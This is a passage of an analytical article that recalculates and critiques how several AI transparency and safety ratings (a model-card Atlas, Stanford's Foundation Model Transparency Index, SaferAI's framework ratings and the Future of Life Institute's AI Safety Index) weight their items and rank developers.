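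A third reading of "unweighted" counts all 36 subsections equally. The website's first page gives only section percentages, but the all-or-nothing rule lets readers work out roughly how many subsections each model earned. For example, Grok 4's 90% for critical risk means it lost 2 of the 20 points, and privacy risks is the only subsection there worth 2 points. By the same reasoning, Grok 4 earned 31 of the 36 subsections overall. Gemini 3 Pro earned between 29 and 31, GPT-5 29 or 30, Qwen3-Max between 20 and 23, and the other four between 24 and 29 each. Grok 4 is therefore first or tied for first on this count, and Qwen3-Max is last.

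The claim that weighting reveals what an unweighted score hides is only partly right, at least for these eight models. Qwen3-Max, with nearly all its safety evaluation missing, comes last under every weighting of subsections or sections tried here. Heavier safety weights do widen its gap to the next model up, from 5.4 points under equal section weights to 7 under the published weights and 11.1 when only the two safety sections count. But its total of 61 under the published weights is high for a model with 16% on safety evaluation.

 

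### One pair that can change order and one that cannot

Under the published weights, GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by one point. It is 24 points ahead on safety evaluation and 10 ahead on critical risk, but trails by 60 on implementation, 30 on intended use and 6.7 on model details. Their order therefore depends on the weights. Gemini 3 Pro would lead if the weight on safety evaluation fell from 25% to below 21.7%, with the other sections keeping their relative shares. Raising the weight on implementation from 5% to 6.6% would also put it ahead.

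If every possible weighting of the eight sections is equally likely, GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro in only 15.5% of cases. Many possible weightings are lopsided, so this isn't a reason to prefer Gemini 3 Pro, but it does show that GPT-5's second place depends on caring mainly about safety tests. A reader who does can rank GPT-5 higher with some confidence, because its lead grows to almost 18 points when only the two safety sections count.

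GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max have the same percentages on six of the eight sections. GPT-5 leads 80% to 55% and 100% to 16% on the other two, so no section weights can put Qwen3-Max ahead.

The guarantee covers changes to the section weights but not to the points within a section. GPT-5 lost 4 points on critical risk, so it lacks either the harmful manipulation or the child safety subsection. Qwen3-Max earned the points for one of those two, possibly the one GPT-5 lacks. If so, a rater who put nearly all the weight on that subsection could rank Qwen3-Max above GPT-5.

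One model dominates the other in only 4 of the 28 pairs: GPT-5 dominates Qwen3-Max, and Gemini 3 Pro dominates Qwen3-Max, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the other pairs would keep their order under any realistic weights. For example, Grok 4 doesn't dominate Qwen3-Max, because it scores 90 on model details and Qwen3-Max scores 93.3, but Qwen3-Max would catch up only if model details counted for more than 92% of the total.

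### Item scores that weights cannot correct

All these recalculations take the item scores as given, and a one-point lead can disappear if the judges get one subsection wrong. Mamirov and colleagues rely on majority voting to prevent errors, but voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten language-model judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on judging whether one sentence follows from another and found that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

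Both studies estimate how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth by dividing the number of judges by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × the average correlation between their errors. At the correlations they measured, 0.21 and 0.39, three judges are worth 2.1 and 1.7 independent votes, respectively. Neither study concerned model cards, and checking whether a document mentions jailbreaks is probably easier than the tasks Kohli set. Still, Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between their judges and human raters.

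Human raters would not have been a perfect standard either. In *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written model and data cards, two students scored the quality of the same 100 cards, and their scores correlated at only 0.44. Two of the language-model judges correlated at 0.67 and 0.70 with the first student, but at 0.49 and 0.37 with the second. Rating quality on a five-point scale is more subjective than checking whether something is present, which is an argument for the website's simple rule.

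Scores also depend on which documents are read. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) scored 26 models that write code on how much their developers disclose about ethical sourcing, such as consent for training data and workers' pay. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when they used model cards alone and 2.82 when they also followed the references that developers declare. Among large changes from one release to the next, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the wider set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements.

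Their results support looking beyond the card, as the Atlas does, though they point out that the Atlas finds its material by web search instead of following declared references. They also found documents that attached evidence to the wrong model or version. Web search could introduce the same error into the Atlas, and some of its scores are worth checking for this. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 72% on safety evaluation, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 44%.

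Grok 4, which ranks first, scored 100% for safety evaluation, meaning that the judges found documentation for all nine subsections, including hallucinations. But xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of refusals, jailbreaks, deception, sycophancy and political bias, and none of hallucination. The program may have found a hallucination test in another public document, or the judges may have been wrong. Without the 4 points for hallucinations, Grok 4 would score 89.5 and still lead under the published weights, but on the two safety sections alone it would fall behind GPT-5, with 86.7 to GPT-5's 91.1.

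The date of a disclosure has no effect on the score. Grok 4 has the highest total of the eight models, although its system card is dated 20 August 2025, weeks after the model's release. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote in Fortune on 17 July that the model had come out without a system card.

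## Foundation Model Transparency Index: one hundred items that count the same

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives every item the same weight, whereas Mamirov and colleagues chose a number of points for each subsection of the Atlas. A developer's score is the number of yes answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover safety tests of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes, as well as water use and government contracts. The 2025 edition, the third, rates 13 companies on one flagship model each, such as Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI.

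### How a developer earns a point

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote their own answers to the index's 100 questions, called indicators. The index team answered for the other six, including Anthropic, using public documents. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores, and their responses raised the average score by 9.71 points.

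Each item earns a full point or nothing. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains each of Anthropic's scores. Anthropic earned the point on web crawling by naming its crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. It got no point for the item on how much data workers earn, where they live and what protects them, because it described only the protections. It also named two methods of cleaning training data, but the raters refused the point because it introduced them with the word "including", which meant the list might be incomplete.

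A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information an item covers. The raters accept a statement that a contract forbids the company from revealing what it pays for licensed data, or that the company doesn't know its data workers' conditions.

The index scores each indicator yes or no, so the amount of detail doesn't affect the points earned. On risk evaluation, IBM listed seven scores from a test of harmful answers, such as 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaking personal information. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned one point for that indicator.

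### Equal points, unequal subjects

The team groups the indicators into three domains and then into subdomains. Its paper speaks of 18 subdomains, but its own lists contain 19.

| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with the number of indicators in each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what goes into building the model) | 34 | Data acquisition 12, compute 9, data properties 5, data processing 3, methods 3, other resources 2 |
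| Model | 30 | Release 8, risks 5, model mitigations 5, model information 4, model access 4, capabilities 4 |
| Downstream (how people use the model) | 36 | Impact 7, post-deployment monitoring 7, usage data 5, downstream mitigations 5, acceptable use policy 5, model behavior policy 4, accountability 3 |

Each indicator is worth 1% of the total, so a subject's implicit weight is the number of indicators about it. Data acquisition counts for 12%, six times as much as "other resources", which covers the cost of the model and the company's organization chart. The risks subdomain, which covers what the developer tested for and whether outsiders took part, counts for 5%. Safeguards count for 10%, split between model mitigations and downstream mitigations. Adding the indicator on risk thresholds, which the index lists under release, brings the total for risk evaluation and safeguards to 16%. A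 generous count that also includes accountability and monitoring after release reaches 26%.

The three training data subdomains together count for 20%. The Atlas has nearly the opposite emphasis, with 45% for its two safety sections and 15% for model data.

Data acquisition has so many indicators because the team asks separately about each way of getting data and adds one or two follow-up questions. A company that says nothing about data written by paid workers can lose three points, one each for sources, instructions and working conditions. In the same revision, the team merged its old subdomains on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one. These changes may make the questions clearer, but they also change how much each subject counts, since a subject gains weight when its questions are split and loses weight when they are merged.

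The revision left only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged from 2024, and 55 were completely new, so the fall in the average score since then is hard to interpret. The Brazilian magazine Exame put the fall in its headline, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but told readers to treat it with care because the criteria had changed. The set of companies changed too, although seven of the nine rated in both years scored lower.

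Giving each of the 19 subdomains the same weight, 5.3% of the total, would not resolve how much each question should count. The question about the model's cost would be worth 2.6%, six times as much as a question about data acquisition.

In its 2025 paper, the team explains at length why it changed the questions and admits that some earlier ones gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, but it gives no reason for counting every question equally. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists how to compute scores among the questions the team discusses with its advisory board, so the team doesn't seem to regard the matter as closed. One advantage of equal weighting is that anyone can check a total of 46 by counting the points in the company's published report.

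### The 2025 totals

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer got 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each. The 13 scores add up to 529, which gives the published average of 40.69. One passage in the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but those scores would give an average of 40.23, so 46 and 31 must be the final scores.

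The paper also reports, for every pair of companies, the share of indicators on which both got the same score. Together with the companies' total scores, this share gives the number of indicators that each company satisfied and the other did not. IBM and Google, for example, match on 46 indicators and differ on 54. IBM's total is 54 points higher, so IBM must have satisfied all 54 of those indicators and Google none of them.

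By the same calculation, IBM satisfies every indicator that any of nine of the other twelve companies satisfies, so no weights could put those nine ahead of IBM. The exceptions are Anthropic and Writer, which each satisfy two indicators that IBM misses, and AI21 Labs, which satisfies one.

IBM's lead is therefore about as secure as a ranking can be, but readers can learn little from it about the companies building the most capable models. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total.

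### Nine frontier developers under other weights

The next table leaves out IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and the image company Midjourney, and shows the scores of the other nine companies recalculated in two ways. One gives each domain a third of the total. The other counts only the 14 indicators on capabilities, risks and model mitigations, which are closest to the evaluation sections of a system card.

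| Developer | Upstream (of 34) | Model (of 30) | Downstream (of 36) | Published total | Each domain one third | Evaluation and risk only (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 17 | 26 | 46 | 45.9 | 8 |
| Google | 8 | 13 | 20 | 41 | 40.8 | 4 |
| Amazon | 6 | 15 | 18 | 39 | 39.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 13 | 21 | 35 | 34.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 14 | 7 | 32 | 32.8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 12 | 12 | 31 | 31.3 | 3 |
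| Alibaba | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 | 26.6 | 2 |
| Mistral | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 17.8 | 2 |
| xAI | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 13.9 | 1 |

*Own calculation from the published totals, the subdomain percentages, and the average, median and spread of each domain.*

Weighting the three domains equally would barely change the published total, because they already have 34%, 30% and 36% of the indicators.

Weighting by subdomain makes a little more difference. The paper reports each company's average over 15 of the larger subdomains. On that measure, Amazon passes Google (42% to 40%) and Meta passes DeepSeek (37% to 33%), while the other five companies keep their ranks.

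On the evaluation and risk indicators, OpenAI rises from fourth place to a tie with Anthropic for first, and Google falls to a tie with DeepSeek for fourth, behind Amazon. If the five questions on downstream mitigations replace the four on capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI still tie, with 12 points out of 15, ahead of Amazon with 10 and Google with 8. The overall ranking is therefore not good evidence that Google or Amazon does better than OpenAI on safety reporting. But with so few yes-or-no items, ties are common, and one generous or strict decision by the raters could break them.

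OpenAI places lower in the published ranking because it scored only 1 of 34 points in the upstream domain. Without that domain, OpenAI would be second with 34 points, and Google and Amazon would have 33 each. Google stays ahead of OpenAI as long as the upstream domain counts for more than 6.9% of the total, so a reader who gives even modest weight to training data and computing resources can accept the published order of those two.

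For most of the nine, however, the upstream domain matters less than its 34% share suggests. Their upstream scores range only from 0 to 11, because nearly all of them keep their data and computing secret. Downstream scores range from 7 to 26, so the downstream domain separates frontier developers the most.

xAI is last in this table under every weighting. The Atlas rated the same model, Grok 3, at 75.5 out of 100 and gave it full marks for critical risk, whereas here it has no points in either the risks or the model mitigations subdomain. Different weights can't explain a gap like that. The Atlas's program looks for any public documentation of a subject, while the Stanford-led team requires particular facts. The Atlas score is also from April 2026, months after the index came out, and its web search may have found newer documents or ones about a different model.

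### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 46 to 35. The team writes that Anthropic "essentially dominates" OpenAI, since it earns nearly every point that OpenAI earns. The two companies score the same on 85 indicators. Of the other 15, Anthropic alone satisfies 13 and OpenAI alone satisfies 2, which accounts for the 11-point gap.

OpenAI's two extra points are for its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its policy on keeping and deleting user data. Anthropic has a bug bounty too, but doesn't disclose some of its key terms. Anthropic's data policy doesn't make clear how a user's deletion request affects the training data of current and future models.

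Anthropic's 13 extra points come from these subdomains:

- usage data: 3
- data acquisition, model access and acceptable use policy: 2 each
- model information, release, impact and model behavior policy: 1 each

None of them concerns capabilities, risks or mitigations. The two companies satisfy the same indicators on those subjects, so they tie in the last column of the table.

OpenAI can lead only if the weights on its two indicators add up to more than the weights on Anthropic's 13:

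w(bug bounty) + w(data retention) > w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₃

If the other 98 indicators keep equal weights, each of OpenAI's two would have to count for more than 6.5 times as much as any other indicator to put OpenAI ahead. Together they would make up over 11.7% of the total instead of 2%. Probably no reader would want that. Anthropic could also close both gaps with a few paragraphs, and then no weights would put OpenAI ahead.

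Reweighting the three domains can't put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic leads in all three. OpenAI leads in only one subdomain, post-deployment monitoring, by 5 points to 4. For OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, that subdomain would have to count for more than 47% of the total, up from 7%.

The order of most other pairs depends more on how the 100 indicators are weighted. The table below gives four more pairs, with the share of all possible weightings that would reverse their published order.

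| Published order | Only the leader satisfies | Only the other satisfies | Lead | Weightings that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 13 | 2 | 11 | 0.09% |
| Anthropic over Google | 14 | 9 | 5 | 14.3% |
| Amazon over OpenAI | 13 | 9 | 4 | 19.2% |
| Google over Amazon | 10 | 8 | 2 | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek over Meta | 15 | 14 | 1 | 42.5% |

*Own calculation from the published totals and the share of indicators on which each pair matches.*

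The last column can be calculated without simulation. When every weighting is equally likely, the weights behave like waiting times between random arrivals, so comparing two sums of weights reduces to counting heads in coin tosses. If the leader alone satisfies a indicators and the other company alone satisfies b, the other company's chance of scoring higher equals the chance of at least a heads in a + b − 1 tosses. Anthropic alone satisfies 13 indicators and OpenAI alone satisfies 2, so OpenAI's chance of beating Anthropic is the chance of at least 13 heads in 14 tosses, or 15 in 16,384.

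These percentages probably make the rankings look more robust than they are. Drawing 100 separate weights at random tends to spread the weight fairly evenly over subjects, but a person who disagrees with the index would usually raise or lower the weight of a whole subject. For example, only 19.2% of random weightings put OpenAI ahead of Amazon, but OpenAI ranks ahead if the index covers only evaluation and risk.

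DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta could also disappear without any change in the weights. The two raters initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, and one more point for Meta or one fewer for DeepSeek would produce a tie.

If the way the team collected information affected the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, it probably didn't help Anthropic. OpenAI wrote its own report, while the team wrote Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the rest, partly because they could disclose new information in them. The gap may also reflect which companies were willing to take part, and although Anthropic didn't write its own report, it did discuss its scores with the team at length.

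The choice of indicators may have lowered OpenAI's score. The team acknowledges that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic on some topics that no indicator covers, such as its models' effects on users' mental health. OpenAI would tie with Anthropic if the team added 11 indicators on which only OpenAI earned the point.

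## SaferAI: judged weights inside four equal dimensions

Each of SaferAI's four dimensions counts for 25% of the total, and its researchers decide how much each item matters within a dimension. By contrast, Stanford's index counts every question equally, and the Atlas gives each subsection its own weight. SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, so a good model card doesn't raise a developer's score.

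Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that had published a framework as promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Mistral had promised a framework but not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never promised one, so none of the three has a score. The researchers scored each company on 65 criteria and published all 780 scores with their weights, so readers can recalculate the totals.

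### Why model cards don't count

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted system cards and published research. Stelling and colleagues stopped counting them because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a card may record something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming (a search for dangers nobody has listed yet) in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, the raters can't tell whether it continues. Counting everything would also favor large companies, which publish more, and cards differ in depth even within one company.

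SaferAI takes each framework at face value, so its scores don't reflect that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share test results. The criteria also don't measure how good a promised process is, so a company can earn a high score for defining the capability level at which it will add safeguards, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

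### From a sentence in a policy to a percentage

Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely mentions it, 25% if it covers it partly, 50% moderately, 75% well, 90% excellently, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two mid-range levels of coverage.

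Firm promises ("we will") score higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score for having a committee that advises management on risk. Wording also has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

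When a company can meet a goal in two ways, the rating uses the higher score. For example, a company can define its measures against model theft and show that they are sufficient, or it can have outsiders verify them. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. Outside verification has not scored higher for any of the twelve companies, so the rule has not yet changed a total.

One researcher did the first scoring for three of the dimensions and another did governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

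Risk identification has the fewest criteria, nine, and the table shows all of its weights. The last column is the highest score any of the twelve companies got.

| Group (weight in the dimension) | Criterion | Weight in the group | Share of the overall total | Anthropic | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks (40%) | Covers the main risks in the literature | 50% | 5.0% | 50 | 75 |
| | Justifies the risks it leaves out | 50% | 5.0% | 25 | 50 |
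| Unknown risks (20%) | Looks for them internally | 70% | 3.5% | 0 | 10 |
| | Has third parties look for them | 30% | 1.5% | 0 | 10 |
| Risk modeling (40%) | Publishes models of how each risk could cause harm | 40% | 4.0% | 25 | 50 |
| | Method: defined precisely | 70% of 40% | 2.8% | 25 | 50 |
| | Method: uses red-teaming findings | 15% of 40% | 0.6% | 0 | 10 |
| | Method: puts severe and probable risks first | 15% of 40% | 0.6% | 25 | 75 |
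| | Has third parties check the models | 20% | 2.0% | 50 | 50 |

*Shares of the overall total are own arithmetic.*

Anthropic's score works out from the bottom as follows:

- Known risks: (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 25) = 37.5
- Unknown risks: (0.7 × 0) + (0.3 × 0) = 0
- Method: (0.7 × 25) + (0.15 × 0) + (0.15 × 25) = 21.25
- Risk modeling: (0.4 × 25) + (0.4 × 21.25) + (0.2 × 50) = 28.5
- Risk identification: (0.4 × 37.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 28.5) = 26.4

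SaferAI publishes this as 26%. It adds 6.6 points to Anthropic's overall score, since the dimension counts for a quarter.

The two criteria on known risks have the largest weights in the rating, at 5% each. A commitment not to interfere with the findings of evaluations counts for only 0.19%. That seems low, since the value of every other test result depends on that commitment. The weight doesn't affect the companies' ranking, though, because all twelve score 0 on this criterion.

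Because each dimension is fixed at 25%, a subject also doesn't count for more when it has more criteria, unlike in Stanford's index, and splitting a criterion in two would only divide its weight. Risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, has 21 criteria, so each is worth 1.2% of the total on average, against 2.8% in risk identification.

### The scores

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
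|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| Peer ceiling | 54 | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 |

Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, ranks third. xAI and Nvidia rank below Amazon with 16% each, followed by Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%.

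The scores are low partly because SaferAI takes its standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an aspiration and don't claim that any AI company could meet them all today.

Although the four dimensions have equal weights, those with a wider spread of scores can affect the ranking more. Governance scores range from 7 to 49 across the twelve companies, so governance can create a gap of up to 10.5 points between two companies' overall scores. Scores for risk analysis and evaluation range only from 5 to 28, so that dimension can create a gap of at most 5.8 points.

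### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows what a company would score if it matched the highest existing score on every criterion, with the usual weights applied. Stelling and colleagues call this the peer ceiling. In risk identification, the "Highest" column above gives 62.5 for known risks, 10 for unknown risks and 49.1 for risk modeling, which combine to 46.6 for the dimension.

The overall ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%, which Stelling and colleagues take as a sign that much stronger frameworks are feasible now. Some of the best answers come from low-ranked companies. Cohere, which ranks last overall, scores highest on putting severe and probable risks first. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta scores highest. Stelling and colleagues concede that companies with less advanced models may find it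 easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The ceiling depends on the weights, just as each company's score does. Governance has by far the highest ceiling of the four dimensions, because companies can copy banking's audit committees and risk officers. The overall ceiling would be 49.5% if governance counted for 10% and the other three dimensions for 30% each, and 58% if governance counted for 40% and the others for 20% each.

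### Three close pairs

Anthropic and OpenAI would keep first and second place under any reasonable change to the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon on every dimension, and Anthropic scores higher than G42 on every dimension. G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance counted for more than 81% of the total, and Meta would pass Anthropic only if risk analysis and evaluation counted for more than 76%.

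The order of the top two is much less secure. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance and 3 on risk treatment, but trails by 6 on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis and evaluation. Its average gap on the three dimensions other than governance is (−6 − 7 + 3)/3 = −3.33, so it ranks ahead of OpenAI only if governance counts for more than 3.33/(3.33 + 14) = 19.2% of the total.

These published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so each gap could be off by up to a point. Rounding alone could put the break-even weight anywhere from 13% to 25%. Calculating from the 65 criterion scores avoids this rounding, and the table gives both results. Its last column shows the share of all possible weightings of the four dimensions that keep the published order, using the exact formula for two developers.

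| Published order | Holds while | Break-even, published scores | Break-even, criterion scores | Weightings that keep the order (published / criterion scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | governance counts for more than | 19.2% | 18.3% | 57% / 58% |
| G42 over Meta | governance counts for more than | 13.8% | 12.5% | 66% / 69% |
| Meta over Google DeepMind | risk treatment counts for less than | 32.3% | 28.7% | 67% / 62% |

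*Own calculation. The other three dimensions keep equal shares of the remaining weight in the break-even columns.*

A critic could reasonably choose weights that put OpenAI first. Stelling and colleagues themselves describe identifying risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable as inputs that other parts of risk management rely on. A rater who therefore gave risk identification and risk analysis 30% each, and treatment and governance 20% each, would put OpenAI ahead by 32.6 to 32.1.

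One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, the dimension that keeps Anthropic in front, and another did it for the other three dimensions. If the governance scorer was a little more generous, the effect would be much like giving governance more weight. The later reviews compared companies with each other, so they would catch favoritism towards one company more easily than generosity towards all of them.

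Anthropic's lead, 1.1 points before rounding, also depends on single criteria. Anthropic scores 100% and OpenAI 0% on how often a company evaluates its models, a criterion worth 1.25% of the total. If SaferAI dropped it and let the four related criteria share its weight, OpenAI would lead by 0.1 points. Raising a company's score from 25% to 50% on either of the two heaviest criteria adds 1.25 points to its total, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between those two scores isn't always clear.

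Replacing the judged weights with a plain average of the 65 criteria would help Anthropic. It would score 34.5 and OpenAI 30.2, because treatment and governance contain 41 of the criteria. G42, Meta and Google DeepMind would follow in their published order with 25.2, 19.4 and 18.8.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is the smallest of the three. It is 0.75 points on the published dimension scores but 0.4 when calculated from the criteria. The gap between these two figures comes mostly from the group on key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how dangerous a model has become. Meta's scores of 50, 0 and 25 on its three criteria, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, give 25%, but SaferAI publishes 33%. For G42, the same calculation gives 17% against a published 22%. The cause might be a scoring rule missing from the table of weights or a mistake in the spreadsheet. Meta stays ahead either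 way, but if the lower figures are right, giving risk treatment a 30% weight would put Google DeepMind ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Google DeepMind's framework higher, with a C to Meta's C-, whereas SaferAI gives more credit for the explicit commitments in Meta's.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write the framework that earned G42 third place. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes to the list of companies and to the results. G42 scores 90% for a management-level risk committee, where the next best score is 25%, and it also has the highest score for involving external auditors.

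This can matter even without bias, because an organization that advises on a document and then grades it will probably have recommended what its own criteria reward. Outsiders can use the published quotations and reasons for each score to check for favorable treatment, but not to work out how G42 would have scored without the advice.

Leaving G42 out wouldn't change the order of the other eleven companies, but it would lower the peer ceiling from 54% to about 52%, mostly because of the risk committee. SaferAI's role matters more for the claim that frontier developers could learn from smaller companies' leading practices, since some of G42's leading practices came from a framework that SaferAI had worked on.

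### What changed after July 2025

SaferAI released an earlier round of these ratings in July 2025, also with 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Where the two rounds can be compared, the weights of the dimensions and main groups are the same. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which reproduces part of the July scores, shows governance at 25% and decision-making at a quarter of that.

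The criteria have changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the search for unknown risks had separate criteria for the testers' method and their expertise, which SaferAI later merged. Risk identification has gone from twelve criteria to nine. In the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a company had to define its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, for "most" risks. The newer criterion requires this for all risks.

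Meta's score on that criterion fell from 90% to 75%, and its overall risk identification score fell from 33% to 23%. Stelling and colleagues say that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's decline probably reflects the revised criteria or a stricter reading of the same text. They also say they keep the method fixed so that readers can track companies over time, but the criteria were reworded between rounds, so readers have to compare individual criteria as well as totals.

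Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the document, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. SaferAI gave version 2.2 a score of 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, a criterion that counts for 3.25% of the total. Version 3 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. A score of 0 on that criterion would lower Anthropic's total by 1.6 percentage points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if its other scores stayed the same. But the new version also adds regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which could raise its scores on other criteria.

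## AI Safety Index: expert reviewers who set their own weights

In its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute weights the six domains equally and lets each reviewer decide how much the items within each domain count. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes a weight for each of its 65 criteria.

### From 37 indicators to one letter per domain

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it in grading sheets, one per domain. The Risk Assessment sheet, for example, describes how each company tested its flagship model for help with biological and chemical weapons. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test and quotes the system card's reasons for its conclusions, while the entry for Mistral Large 3 is "Not Mentioned".

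System cards supply most of the evidence for that indicator. Elsewhere they are one source alongside research papers, policy documents, interviews with executives, news reports and the institute's survey. A good system card can therefore raise a company's grade in one domain while a news report lowers its grade in another. xAI failed the Current Harms domain after reviewers read reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

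Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Most are professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs an advocacy group. The institute assigned each reviewer the domains closest to their expertise, and the reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B+ is 3.3 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

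The Future of Life Institute asks reviewers for only one grade per company per domain. They don't score the individual indicators, although Axios wrote that they "assigned grades across 37 indicators". The institute describes the indicators on its grading sheets as "a collection of facts about the companies", and a reviewer turns several pages of these facts into a letter grade in a single judgment. The sheets also show which indicators correspond to duties under the EU's code of practice or laws such as SB 53, but the institute says this is background and not a rubric.

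### What an indicator counts for

If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up 1/10 × 1/6, or 1.7%, of a company's total, since each domain counts for one-sixth. Each of the four in Governance & Accountability would make up 4.2%. Three of those four are about whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the total, compared with 2.8% for the indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations, which is one of six in its domain.

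Reviewers weren't asked to use those weights, and few would choose them. But readers can't find out which weights they did choose. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers see only an average of grades from several reviewers, each using their own weights. Publishing the individual grades would show how far the reviewers disagreed, but probably not why. Each reviewer gives at most nine letter grades in a domain, one per company, which is too few to work out the weights of up to ten indicators that have no scores of their own.

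As with SaferAI's dimensions, adding indicators to a domain doesn't increase its weight. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms this year, on safety incidents and military use, and the domain still counts for a sixth of the overall grade.

A reviewer's weights can also differ from one company to the next. Several of the nine companies are seeking defense work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose Pentagon contracts one of them called "questionable military engagements". They may have had good reasons, since Anthropic moved into national-security work early and its model was reportedly linked to a strike on a school. With a fixed weight, they would still have had to apply the same test to xAI, which has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints".

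In the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute took the four indicators from SaferAI but again let its reviewers set the weights and grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, so SaferAI couldn't have scored them, but the reviewers gave both a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D.

### The case for letting reviewers decide

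The Future of Life Institute says it imposed no fixed weights so that experts could emphasize what they judged most critical. Its indicators are a decent reason to do this. The ten under Information Sharing include whether the company returned the institute's survey, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and how it reports serious incidents to governments. A reviewer who thinks incident reporting matters far more than the other two can grade accordingly, which a yes-or-no count would not allow.

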